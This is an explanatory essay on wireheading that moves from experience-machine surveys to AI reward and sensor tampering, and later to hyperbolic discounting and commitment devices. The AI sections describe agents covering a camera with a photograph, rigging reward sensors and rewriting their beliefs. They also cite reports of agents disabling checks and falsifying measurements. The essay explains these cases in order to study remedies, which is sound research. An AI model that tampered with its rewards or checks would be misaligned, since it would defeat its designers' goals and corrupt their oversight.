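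A larger study by Dan Weijers, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), did test Nozick's original scenario. Weijers gave each student in four first-year marketing and philosophy classes one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's, 66 (84%) chose reality. But about a third of them hadn't accepted the terms of the story, and gave reasons such as a worry that the machine might break down.

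So Weijers wrote a version that should produce less bias. In it, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, and had most of his best experiences there. He must now choose permanently between life in the machine and life outside it, and he won't remember choosing. The students were asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Of the 77 who answered, about 55% recommended the machine.

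Status quo bias probably explains only part of this change. In a similar survey the year before, 60% of 124 students recommended the machine to a stranger who had already spent half his life in one, while 48% of 93 students recommended it to a stranger who was simply offered a place. This difference of 12 percentage points is much smaller than the gap of nearly 40 points between Boris's case and Nozick's. Choosing for someone else and having clearer instructions may account for much of the rest. Weijers thinks the new version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only our mental states matter to our well-being.

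In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) pointed out that Boris's life in the machine is also much more pleasant than his real one. Someone who values both pleasure and reality but gives pleasure more weight, like the greenhouse robot with a large *w*, would recommend the machine.

Rowland therefore made the two lives equally pleasant and asked 81 people recruited online to choose between them. This time 73 (90%) chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

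The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people weren't given the option of answering that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist ought to think. Rowland replies that people who thought so should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 mentioned wanting another option. Another objection is that people in this version can choose the real life without giving up any pleasure, so even someone who is 99% sure of hedonism has a reason to choose it in case hedonism is false. The experiment therefore suggests that most people think reality matters, or might matter, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

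Other people seem to be a large part of what makes reality attractive. When Weijers asked 140 American adults about a private machine, 42% said it would be best for them to accept. In a separate group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% would accept.

Unlike the experience machine, the button gives the robot pleasure without any illusion, so a pill may be a closer comparison. Hindriks and Douven found in 2018 that 29% of people would enter an experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave similar pleasure without changing how they perceived the world. However, the pill didn't end their other activities, as the button does.

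### Who is fit to judge?

Almost nobody in these experiments had tried anything like the machine. Weijers told students to imagine that they had already been in one and found it vastly more enjoyable, but imagining this isn't the same as having done it.

Mill thought that experience was essential for comparing pleasures. In *Utilitarianism*, he defended hedonism against the complaint that it was a doctrine fit for pigs. Bentham had held that a simple children's game was as valuable as poetry if it gave as much pleasure, but Mill argued that pleasures also differ in quality. If all or almost all the people who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, then that one is better, even if the other comes in larger amounts.

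Mill's distinction could give a hedonist a reason to refuse the button. If each unit of pleasure from tending is worth more than about 1.7 times as much as a unit from the button, then 6 units from tending are worth more than 10 from the button. The distinction also helps with a case from J. M. E. McTaggart, who imagined an oyster-like creature that feels a very faint pleasure indefinitely. If the best human life contains a million units of pleasure and the oyster gets one unit a year, then after a million years the oyster will have had the better life, unless human pleasures are of a kind that no amount of faint pleasure can outweigh. McTaggart himself accepted that the oyster's life was better. Moore thought that Mill had stopped being a hedonist, because if two experiences are equally pleasant, something other than pleasure must make one of them better.

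Qualified judges are also hard to find. A robot that has pressed the original button will never tend plants again, so it can't compare the two. The day-long button from the last section allows a comparison, and after two presses the robot valued a day with the button at 0.75 and a day of tending at 0.6. A hedonist could say that experience had brought the robot closer to the truth, since it used to value a day containing a full unit of pleasure at 0. Someone else could look at the same numbers and say that the button had changed what the robot wanted, so of course the changed robot approved.

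Mill's partial answer was that people who give themselves up to lower pleasures have often lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones, so their preference doesn't count. We could check whether the robot still enjoys tending as much as it used to. If it does and still prefers the button, it knows both pleasures, and we should take its opinion seriously. If a day of tending now brings it only 0.2 units of pleasure, the button may have ruined its ability to compare the two. The same would be true of a drug user who now finds everything else dull. A judge may also crave something without enjoying it, which matters a great deal in addiction.

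But we can't disqualify judges just because they disagree with us. Someone who has never taken the drug doesn't know what it is like, and a heavy user may no longer know what life is like without it. People who took it and recovered might be better judges, although both the drug and the recovery have changed them.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices are difficult because you can't know what the result is like until you've chosen it, and by then you will care about different things. Suppose you can become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say that it's wonderful, but they are judging by values that you don't have, and you can't assign a utility to the new life beforehand. Paul thinks that real choices such as having a child can be similar. She suggests that you can instead choose by asking whether you want to discover what the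 new life would be like.

A robot that values pleasure for its own sake has a serious problem. It may know that the button sends a signal of 1 without knowing how that will feel, and it can't undo a press that turns out badly. A robot that cares only about plants doesn't have this problem, because it can decide without knowing what the pleasure is like, as long as it knows that the plants will die.

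### What an agent wants and what it has reason to want

People often want things that they know are bad for them. Sidgwick gives the example of someone who wants champagne that is sure to disagree with him. A hedonist thinks an agent can also make the opposite mistake and fail to want something that would be good for it.

A hedonist can therefore accept the earlier argument that an agent judging by its present goals will refuse the button, and still think the refusal is a mistake. Even a proof of hedonism wouldn't make the greenhouse robot press the button. The robot could follow every step of the proof and go on watering the tomatoes, unless it also wanted its goals to be the right ones.

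Hedonists may even have a reason to prefer agents that refuse pleasure. Sidgwick thought we miss many of the best pleasures if we think only about our own happiness, because we can enjoy them only when we care about something else. He concluded that we shouldn't always consciously aim at pleasure, and that it makes sense to pursue things like truth and beauty for their own sakes because people who do so are happier.

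Suppose a gardener who cares about plants gets 0.6 units of pleasure a day from the work, while one who gardens only for pleasure gets 0.5. Over time these are worth 6 and 5. If someone offers them a pleasure button worth 10 at the start, the second gardener will press it and the first will refuse. If the chance of being offered the button is *q*, the second gardener can expect 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 + 5*q*, which is more than 6 only if *q* is over 20%. So if such buttons are rare, a hedonist should hope to be the gardener who cares about plants. If she were offered the button, refusing it would lose her 4 units of pleasure, but a hedonist could accept that risk in advance for the extra enjoyment that caring about plants was likely to bring.

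## Whether the goal is about the world or about the agent's own measurements

A robot that wants healthy plants for their own sake will refuse the button, and if it judges by its present goals, it will also refuse to have them rewritten. But the robot can't tell directly whether a plant is healthy. It has a camera and a program that turns the image into a score. Its goal could be healthy plants or an image that scores well.

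If the robot tapes a photograph of a thriving tomato plant over the lens and stops work, the image scores 1 a day while the plants die. The photograph is therefore worth 10 to a robot whose goal is about images and nothing to one whose goal is about plants.

This failure differs from changing one's goals because the robot with the photograph still has the same utility function. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule it out, just as it doesn't rule out the case of the chess program that could tamper with its board. The robot might even stop an owner from replacing its utility function and then continue looking at the photograph.

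Wyeth and Hutter show that AIXI can work without reward, pursuing many other utility functions as long as they are continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. (Without this condition there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, the agent should take a certain action eventually, but always does better by waiting one more step.) But these functions score histories of actions and observations, so an agent pursuing one can still favour a fake observation, as the goal-seeking agent with the delusion box did.

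### Scoring the world that the agent infers

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its record of actions and observations. It then scores the state of the world in that model rather than the observations themselves.

Hibbard began with his own dogs, which he couldn't see as he wrote. He was confident that they were in the kitchen and, since he couldn't hear them, that they were resting. He also judged that they were reasonably happy. Because he wants them to be well, he has a reason to avoid delusions about how they are. A film on television also shows him things that aren't happening, but they don't change his beliefs about the real world because he knows it is a film.

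The robot remembers taping the photograph to the lens, so it can infer that the image is no longer evidence about the plants. Without a record of its own actions, it would have only images to go by, and might draw the same conclusion from a good photograph of a thriving plant as from the plant itself. Hibbard says his result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's, because they defined their agents' goals by observations alone.

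In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the world contains something like a switch, which resets at random every four steps. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly guesses the next setting, and 0 otherwise. It can also override its sensor and show itself any setting it likes. If it leaves the sensor alone, it can predict the setting on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average utility is

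(3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/4 = 0.875.

An agent whose utility depends on correctly guessing the switch's actual state leaves the sensor alone, because if it kept overriding the sensor, it would lose track of the switch and average only 0.5. An agent whose utility depended on the sensor reading would override the sensor, since it could then make the reading match its guess every time and average 1.

Hibbard's agent keeps observing the world because it needs information about it to do well. He notes that the agent would no longer have this reason if nothing happened by chance, because once it had learned an accurate model, it could predict everything without looking. The greenhouse robot would still need its camera, since pests and weather are not fully predictable.

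The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function will score. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification to match against its model once it has learned one. For example, the utility could be 1 when a man named John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, with a description and photographs to help the agent identify him. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard argues from two small examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents would avoid tampering with their sensors.

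### Applying the present function to predicted outcomes

Daniel Dewey proposed a related design in 2011, the observation-utility maximizer, which is a form of present-goal evaluation. A reward maximizer predicts what number its scoring program will produce, so it favors plans that make the program always produce 1. Dewey's agent instead predicts what will happen and scores that prediction with its current program.

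The score here is a step in the agent's calculation, not something the agent tries to bring about. Some critics objected that any machine that picks the highest score is a reward maximizer. But a shopper who uses a scale to find the heaviest melon also picks the highest reading, and has no reason to press down on the scale.

This design protects the scoring program. Whether it also protects the camera depends on what the program scores. If it scores only the predicted image, the photograph still gets a high score. If it scores the whole history, including the robot's actions, it can give 0 to any history in which the robot tapes something over the lens.

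In the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable scoring rule of this second kind exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. The rule can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. In one of their grid worlds, it would reward the agent only for moving one step up, moving one step right, and stopping. They note that a designer who knew this much could usually just program the steps. A more useful rule would recognize a finished job however the agent did it, and wouldn't be fooled by a kind of tampering nobody had thought of.

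### Reward as evidence about the goal

Designers often can't write down the goal, so they may want the agent to learn it. This gives the agent another way to cheat, because it can arrange the evidence to favor a goal that is easier to satisfy. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when this problem arises for some types of agent. Everitt and Hutter built their value reinforcement learning on that paper's principle that an agent's actions shouldn't change what it expects to believe about its true goal.

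In their chess example, a program can either draw a game or lose it. It assigns a probability of two-thirds to its owner valuing a loss at −1, and one-third to the odd possibility that its owner values a loss at 1. A draw is worth 0 in either case. The program can also set its reward sensor to always read 1.

Suppose the program loses on purpose with the sensor rigged to report a reward of 1. That reward after a loss fits only the odd possibility that its owner wanted it to lose, so the program will become certain that this is true. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to a level game. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, an agent that learns from reward in this way values every action just as a reward maximizer would.

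They therefore allow the agent to take an action only if, for every state *s* that it might lead to and every possible reward *r*,

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

B is the probability that the agent will observe the reward *r* in that state, taking any tampering into account. C is the probability that the agent's true utility function assigns the state a value of *r*, based on the agent's current beliefs about that function.

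If the program loses with the sensor fixed, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, but C gives it only 1/3. The constraint therefore forbids the plan. If the program loses with an honest sensor, both probabilities are 1/3, so the constraint allows it. But the program values an honest loss at

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

which is less than 0, so it keeps the game level.

The program can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Your belief about whether there is any milk should change when you see the milk, not when you decide to look. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

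They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor settings. The sensor could be accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent used two states with accurate sensors to work out how likely each of ten utility functions was. In most configurations of the simulation, the constraint then allowed it to choose only states with accurate sensors.

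The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot that works for years. The designer must also make B and C agree whenever the sensor is working correctly. Even then, the constraint allows some tampering. If the chess program gave the two possibilities equal probability, it could reverse its sensor, because both probabilities would stay at 1/2. It would then learn the opposite of what its owner wanted. Everitt and Hutter reply that the agent gains nothing from tampering that the constraint allows, and is unlikely to tamper by accident.

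### Which design removes which incentive

Everitt and colleagues compare designs using causal influence diagrams, which show what can affect what in a decision. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximize, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when making it.

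An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a diamond. For the greenhouse robot, one chain runs from its decision to the lens, the image, and then the reward, so covering the lens may increase the reward. A chain doesn't prove that the agent has a reason, because an arrow only shows that an effect is possible.

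The diagrams distinguish tampering with the reward rule from tampering with its input. A self-driving car would be tampering with the input if it found a bug in its satellite receiver that made it seem to have arrived, and then stopped driving. Ordinary actions such as turning a camera also change the input, so the paper counts a change as tampering only if it moves the relation between the world and the observation outside the range the designer intended.

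One of the paper's grid worlds resembles the greenhouse with the photograph. The agent sees four nearby squares and gets reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can stick a fake diamond to part of its view by visiting a certain square. An ordinary reward maximizer does best by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

The main remedy, which develops Hibbard's idea, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. The agent starts with a clear view and can remove the fake diamonds later, so keeping track of the real ones will help it predict what it sees more accurately. The reward function can then use the agent's beliefs about the real diamonds.

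However, learning can change how the agent stores its beliefs. Suppose the robot stores "90% likely to be healthy" as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function reads the first number. After more training, the robot might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function would still read the first number, so it would treat healthy plants as dying. If the robot foresees this, it may try to keep its old model of the world. It has no reason to do so if it ignores future changes to its model when it plans.

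The paper's results for the different designs are roughly these:

| Design | Tampering with the rule | Tampering with the input | What the result assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | May pay | May pay | Nothing further |
| Uses its present rule and foresees the effects of changing it | Pays only to preserve the rule | May pay | The rule scores only the state of the world, doesn't directly affect it, and gives no clues about how it will change |
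| Uses its present rule and ignores the effects of changing it | Doesn't pay | May pay | The same, except that the rule may give clues |
| Gets reward based on its full history | May pay | Doesn't pay under a suitable rule | Some fixed policy reliably does the task |
| Gets reward based on its beliefs and ignores changes to its world model | May pay | Doesn't pay | The rule stays fixed and reads the beliefs correctly, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions |

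If the assumptions hold, a designer can remove both incentives by combining the third and fifth designs. The designer still has to find a good reward function, because an agent that never tampers with a bad one will pursue the wrong thing.

The analysis also shows that one precaution, installing a separate camera for the reward, can strengthen the robot's incentive to tamper. If the robot uses the same camera to find its way around and to earn reward, covering the lens leaves it unable to see. If the reward has its own camera, the robot can cover that one and still see. The owner could put the reward camera in a locked box, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable.

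In 2021 they wrote that agents at the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. Since then, according to *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026), researchers have documented agents that disabled checks, leaked answer labels and falsified intermediate measurements. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) still distinguishes tampering with the rule from tampering with the input. It treats a falsified report and a hidden observation as tampering with the input, but tries to remove the incentive to tamper during training.

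### When the model of the world is wrong

An agent whose utility function is defined on its model of the world needs that model to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

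This is a good reply about large, everyday errors, which an owner would probably notice and fix. It is less convincing about rare errors, because a planner that looks for the highest score will tend to find them. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the robot's model, so that the model predicts perfect plants forever when the plan would really kill them. The robot values such a plan at 10 and ordinary tending at 6. If it considers 100 plans, there is about a 1% chance that they include a flawed one. If it considers 100,000, it will almost certainly find one and choose it.

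*The Pointers Problem* notes that people care about the actual state of the world, not their own estimate of it. An AI that tricks someone into thinking things are going well hasn't made them go well. Hibbard's robot can't score the actual future directly, so it has to use its best estimate. Some things people value may also turn out not to exist. If the owner asked for plants full of "vital force", the robot might learn a very accurate model of the greenhouse and find nothing in it that matched.

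The robot might also tamper with its beliefs, like the cleaning robot that writes "the room is clean" into its memory. Majha and colleagues add that an agent could instead change the routine that forms its beliefs, so that any observation supports the most rewarding belief. Both changes would appeal to an agent that wants its future beliefs to score well, but not to a robot that uses its present model to predict what will happen to the plants, because that robot would expect the plants to die whatever it later believed.

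Majha and colleagues tested tampering with rewards and observations, but not beliefs, in simulated grid worlds. In one test, stepping on a blue tile made everything the agent saw look like gold. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently took such opportunities, while more limited agents sometimes missed them.

### A goal that doesn't separate plants from pictures

The robot may also have an accurate model but pursue good images instead of healthy plants. If it learned its goal in a greenhouse where good images always came from healthy plants, its experience fits both goals equally well.

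In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter discuss a utility function that simply counts observed reward. This function fits every reward the agent observes, even if someone has tampered with the sensor, so experience can never rule it out as it can many other wrong guesses about the goal.

Dewey's design also allows for an agent that is unsure of its goal. As Hibbard describes it, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each a probability based on what it has observed. Suppose a robot starts out giving a probability of 5% to reward, 3% to healthy plants, and 92% to other goals, such as tidy beds or wet soil. Experience then rules out everything but reward and healthy plants. The robot is now 62.5% sure that its goal is reward, only because it gave reward a higher probability than healthy plants at the start. It values the photograph at 0.625 × 10, or 6.25, and tending at 6,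 so it chooses the photograph.

Everitt and Hutter hope that utility functions like this will start with too little weight to cause trouble. The example suggests that these functions also need to start with little weight compared with the right goal. The constraint on B and C would still stop the robot here, because the photograph would make full reward certain, while the robot's beliefs about its goal would give full reward a probability of only 62.5%. But if the robot had never considered healthy plants as a possible goal, both probabilities would be 1 and the constraint would allow the photograph.

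The owner could hold photographs up to the camera during training and give no reward for them. This might teach the robot that photographs don't count, but not that it shouldn't use a video screen or talk the owner into giving it high marks. The owner can also only withhold reward for tricks they notice. If a trick fools whatever produces the reward, training will reinforce it.

### When one part of an agent outgrows the others

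An agent that plans may have separate parts for interpreting evidence, suggesting plans, predicting their results, scoring those results and choosing a plan. Some researchers worry that even an agent with a goal about the world could wirehead if one of these parts became much more capable than the rest.

If the part that chooses becomes very good at predicting the scoring part's scores, it might begin to pick plans that mislead the scoring part into giving high scores in future, or even rewire it. The scoring part would still contain a goal about plants, but the robot would behave as though its goal were high scores.

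One reply is that the choosing part would do this only if it had learned to pursue higher future scores. Training it only to make the best choice now would give it no incentive to raise them. And if one part tried to get more computing power for itself, its plan would still have to pass the scoring part.

The reply makes deliberate deception less likely, but a mismatch between the parts can cause trouble without it. In the earlier example, the robot chose a flawed plan because it searched through so many, not because one part deliberately deceived another. Even if its model were ten times more reliable, so that only one plan in 100,000 was flawed, a search through 100,000 plans would still have about a 63% chance of finding at least one flawed plan.

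## Whether a decision made in advance survives temptation

A mismatch between the parts of an agent can also undo a decision that was sound when the agent made it. People often make a good decision to resist a temptation and then yield to it. For example, someone decides on Monday not to drink at Friday's party, knows exactly why, and still has three glasses of wine on Friday. Her goals haven't changed since Monday, and she knows she is drinking alcohol.

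The arguments for refusal mostly assume that if the greenhouse robot decides against the button from across the room, it will decide the same way when the button is within reach. This assumption often fails for people, the intelligent agents whose refusals researchers have studied most.

### How a choice reverses as it comes near

The robot discounts at a constant rate, which economists call exponential discounting. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that people and other animals naturally do something else. Their discounting roughly follows the formula

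V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth now, and k sets how steeply the agent discounts. This is hyperbolic discounting. Value falls quickly over the first few days of delay and slowly after that.

Suppose a gardener with a k of 1 per day is growing tomatoes. She can eat them slightly unripe for 4 units of enjoyment, or wait three more days and get 10. Five days before she can eat them unripe, the early meal is worth 4/(1 + 5), or 0.67, and the ripe one is worth 10/(1 + 8), or 1.11, so she plans to wait. When the day comes, the early meal is worth 4 and the ripe one only 10/(1 + 3), or 2.5, so she eats the tomatoes unripe. This is a preference reversal, a switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one merely because the earlier one is now close.

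Here are her values beside those of a gardener who discounts exponentially, with a factor of 0.9:

| Days until the early meal | Early meal, hyperbolic | Ripe meal, hyperbolic | Early meal, exponential | Ripe meal, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 2.36 | 4.30 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.56 |
| 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 7.29 |

The hyperbolic gardener switches one day before the early meal. The exponential gardener never switches. If the early meal is *d* days away, the ripe meal is worth

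(10 × 0.9^(d + 3))/(4 × 0.9^d) = 2.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.82

times as much to her, and *d* has dropped out. She isn't necessarily patient, though. With a factor of 0.7 the ratio would be 0.86, and she would plan to eat the tomatoes unripe and then do so.

The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if people discount the future by how far away it is, only a constant discount rate guarantees that they will keep to their plans. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 only if the two years still have the same relative weight. A man who particularly enjoys champagne on his birthday can still plan consistently, because he can give that date the same extra weight however far away it is.

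The theorem about realistic agents depends on this too, because its equation applies the same discount factor at every step. A robot that judged by its present goals but discounted hyperbolically could abandon its plans without changing its utility function. If it valued only plants, it would refuse the reward button, but it might pick the tomatoes too early.

### Planning around a later self

Strotz uses the word "spendthrift" for someone who doesn't notice this pattern and keeps making plans she won't follow. Economists now call such a person naive, and someone who foresees her own reversals sophisticated. Strotz gives the sophisticated person two strategies. She can precommit by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it, or she can plan consistently by choosing the best plan among those she will carry out.

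Suppose that five days ahead, a neighbour offers the gardener something worth 0.9 to her at once in exchange for the crop. If she is naive, she refuses because she expects to wait for the ripe tomatoes, which are worth 1.11 to her at that point. She then eats them unripe, which was worth only 0.67 to her when she refused. If she is sophisticated and has no way to stop herself, she foresees the early meal and sells. If she can give the neighbour the greenhouse key until the tomatoes are ripe, she should do that instead of selling, as long as the trouble of arranging it outweighs less than 0.21 of the benefit. She has to hand over the key more than a day before the early meal, because after that she will no longer want to.

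An agent can protect a decision from later temptation with a commitment device, a step taken in advance that removes the temptation or penalizes giving in to it. The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Strotz opens with the lines in which Ulysses tells his crew to tie him up and to "tighten and add to my bonds" if he begs for release. Strotz's modern examples include Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest and his own choice to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up interest he could have used.

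He thought the question was why people don't do this more often, and his answer was uncertainty, because someone who commits in advance can't respond if things change. Suppose frost might ruin the tomatoes during their last three days. Five days ahead, giving up the key is worth 1.11 times the chance of no frost, and keeping it is worth 0.67, so she should keep the key if the chance of frost is above 40%.

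Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since both are giving orders. Strotz doubted that there was a general answer. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and compared the problem to a family of brothers living off an estate. Each year the eldest brother divides up the income and then dies, and the next takes over with his own view of how much each brother's happiness should count. An outsider can't easily say which brother's plan is the family's plan.

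Strotz suggested trusting the plans people make for dates that aren't close. The gardener example supports this. She will enjoy the ripe meal 2.5 times as much as the early one. A hundred days ahead, she values it about 2.43 times as much, so she is comparing the meals almost entirely by how good they are. On the day, she values it less than the early meal only because it is three days further off. This is a good reason to trust her earlier judgment about waiting, though she may have been wrong about other things, such as how hungry she would be.

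### Resolving to wait

A commitment device changes the situation. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that a rational agent can sometimes manage without one by being resolute. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if she would otherwise choose differently when the time comes.

A resolute gardener turns down the neighbour's 0.9, keeps the key and waits. At the start, she values this plan at 1.11. When the tomatoes become edible, she is also better off than if she had sold them, because she has a ripe meal coming that is worth 2.5 to her then, instead of no tomatoes. McClennen's defence of resolve relies on plans like this one, which the agent can justify both when she makes them and when she has to act on them.

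Critics reply that when the day comes, the gardener can no longer go back and sell five days earlier. She can have 4 or 2.5, and under the orthodox theory of rational choice she should take the 4. McClennen can answer that anyone who reasons this way would have had to sell. This shows that resolve is useful, but the gardener still needs a way to exercise it while the tomatoes are in front of her.

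Richard Holton thinks that we make resolutions precisely to withstand desires and beliefs that we expect to have later. On his account, a person shows weakness of will when she gives up a resolution that she should have kept. Philosophers have usually defined weakness of will as akrasia, or acting against your own judgement of what is best. But people who give in to ordinary temptation have often changed their minds about what is best, according to a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

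Holton draws on a study by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, which Metapsychology's review of his book describes. Children could have their less preferred sweet immediately or wait for their favourite. When they had rated the two sweets as close in value, the tempted children tended to lower their rating of the one they were waiting for. Holton calls this "judgment shift". It is a serious problem for an agent that plans to resist temptation by reconsidering its decision, because the temptation may already have changed its judgement. Holton's remedy is to avoid reconsidering, but an agent that does this will also ignore good reasons to change its plan, such as a forecast of frost for a gardener.

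Holton thinks addiction is usually different. Addicts often go on believing that they shouldn't take the drug, and take it anyway.

Holton also argues that resisting temptation uses up willpower, much as exercise tires a muscle, although psychologists have since struggled to reproduce some of the experiments behind this idea. Other philosophers doubt that an intention alone can hold off a strong desire. One proposal is that a resolution also needs a desire to stick to it, and another is that we do better to become people who aren't tempted.

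### Treating many choices as one

People can become more patient by deciding about a whole series of similar choices at once, which Ainslie calls bundling. He uses bundling to explain willpower without assuming a special faculty for it.

Suppose the gardener has a new batch of tomatoes every five days. Taken one at a time, she eats every batch unripe. If she makes a single decision about seven batches on the day the first is fit to eat, the totals are

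Early: 4 × (1 + 1/6 + 1/11 + 1/16 + 1/21 + 1/26 + 1/31) ≈ 5.75

Ripe: 10 × (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/14 + 1/19 + 1/24 + 1/29 + 1/34) ≈ 5.91

so she waits. Waiting costs her 1.5 on the first batch, but the other six are far enough away that she prefers them ripe, and on those she gains about 1.65. Six batches wouldn't quite be enough.

Nobody makes the gardener stick to her decision to wait until the crop is ripe. In Ainslie's account, she sees today's choice as a test case, because if she eats this batch early, she will expect to eat the later ones early too. Ainslie compares her position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players gain if they keep cooperating but each is tempted to cheat in any one round. The players here are the gardener at different times, and a personal rule such as "never before they're ripe" defines what counts as cheating.

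The rule holds only if the gardener believes it. With seven batches, she must think that eating this one early would raise the chance of her eating all the others early by at least 91 percentage points. With fourteen batches, 62 points would be enough. If she can persuade herself that today is an exception, she stops counting the other batches and again compares 4 with 2.5. Strotz noticed how often people begin a resolution with "starting next...". He added that the US Army offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which would attract people who wanted to be committed, but only later.

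In *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) tested bundling on 252 American adults recruited online. They asked people to choose between $500 now and $1,000 later, and adjusted the delay until each person found the two about equally attractive. Then they offered the same totals in three or nine instalments. People accepted longer delays when the money came in instalments, and the effect was largest with nine. Keeping the totals the same avoided a problem in earlier experiments with people, where bundling also made the sums larger. People discount large sums less steeply, so size alone might have explained those results.

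The money was hypothetical, however, and Stein and Madden bound the instalments together, so nobody could change their mind halfway through. Two other experiments come closer to Ainslie's idea. According to the review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, the researchers let one group choose afresh every couple of weeks, told a second group that their first choice would usually predict their later ones, and made a third group choose once for the whole series. People who only heard the suggestion were more patient than those who chose freely, and those bound by their first choice were more patient still. Noticing the pattern seems to help, but not as much as a real commitment.

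Bundling doesn't change what an agent that discounts exponentially prefers, as *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* points out. The exponential gardener values each ripe meal 1.82 times as much as the early one, so she also values seven ripe meals 1.82 times as much as seven early ones. She also doesn't need resolve or a commitment device against her own changes of preference, because when the day comes she still prefers what she planned. She might want a lock to guard against accidents or changes to her values.

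### The marshmallow test

The best-known experiments on waiting are the psychologist Walter Mischel's studies of children at a Stanford nursery school. An adult left a child alone with a treat, and the child could either have it at once or get more by waiting for the adult to come back. Children waited longer when the treat was hidden or when they had learned tricks such as thinking about something fun. These changes made it easier for the children to act on their preference for the larger treat, without giving them a better reason to prefer it.

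The test became famous for a different result. In 1990 Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Philip Peake reported that children who had waited longer later scored higher on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The correlations, based on only 35 children, were 0.57 for mathematics and 0.42 for the verbal test, where 1 would be a perfect match.

In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) analysed data on 918 children from ten places in the United States who took a shorter version of the test, with a limit of seven minutes. They concentrated on the 552 whose mothers hadn't finished college. Among these, children who waited one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) longer scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on school achievement at 15, on average. The difference fell to 0.08 when the researchers allowed for family background, early ability and home life. It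 fell to 0.05, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, when they also allowed for the children's other skills at the time of the test.

Most of the remaining association depended on whether a child could wait 20 seconds. After the adjustment for background, children who waited longer than that did about equally well, whether or not they lasted the full seven minutes. A child who takes the treat within 20 seconds may never have planned to wait, so the association may have little to do with keeping to a decision.

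Michaelson and Munakata analysed the same data differently in *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions* (2020). Using the original studies' approach, they found that waiting predicted three of the five outcomes they tested, most clearly problem behaviour in adolescence. By age 26, though, the children who had waited longer hardly differed from the others once researchers allowed for their backgrounds. Mischel himself helped to follow the Stanford children into their forties. UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test's Predictive Powers* reports that waiting time did not predict about a dozen outcomes, including wealth, smoking and procrastination.

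Children may also have a good reason to give up. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900 under ordinary conditions. After an adult had failed to keep commitments to them, the average was 535 seconds in one group and 394 in another. Waiting is dull, and it isn't worth doing for a second marshmallow that may never arrive. Some of the children who seem to have yielded to temptation may have just become less confident that the second marshmallow would come, and a good planner should take that into account.

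### Wanting without liking

Under hyperbolic discounting, an agent has a single way of valuing rewards, but its preferences can change as the rewards get closer. Some failures to resist temptation seem to happen instead because the brain has more than one system for driving action.

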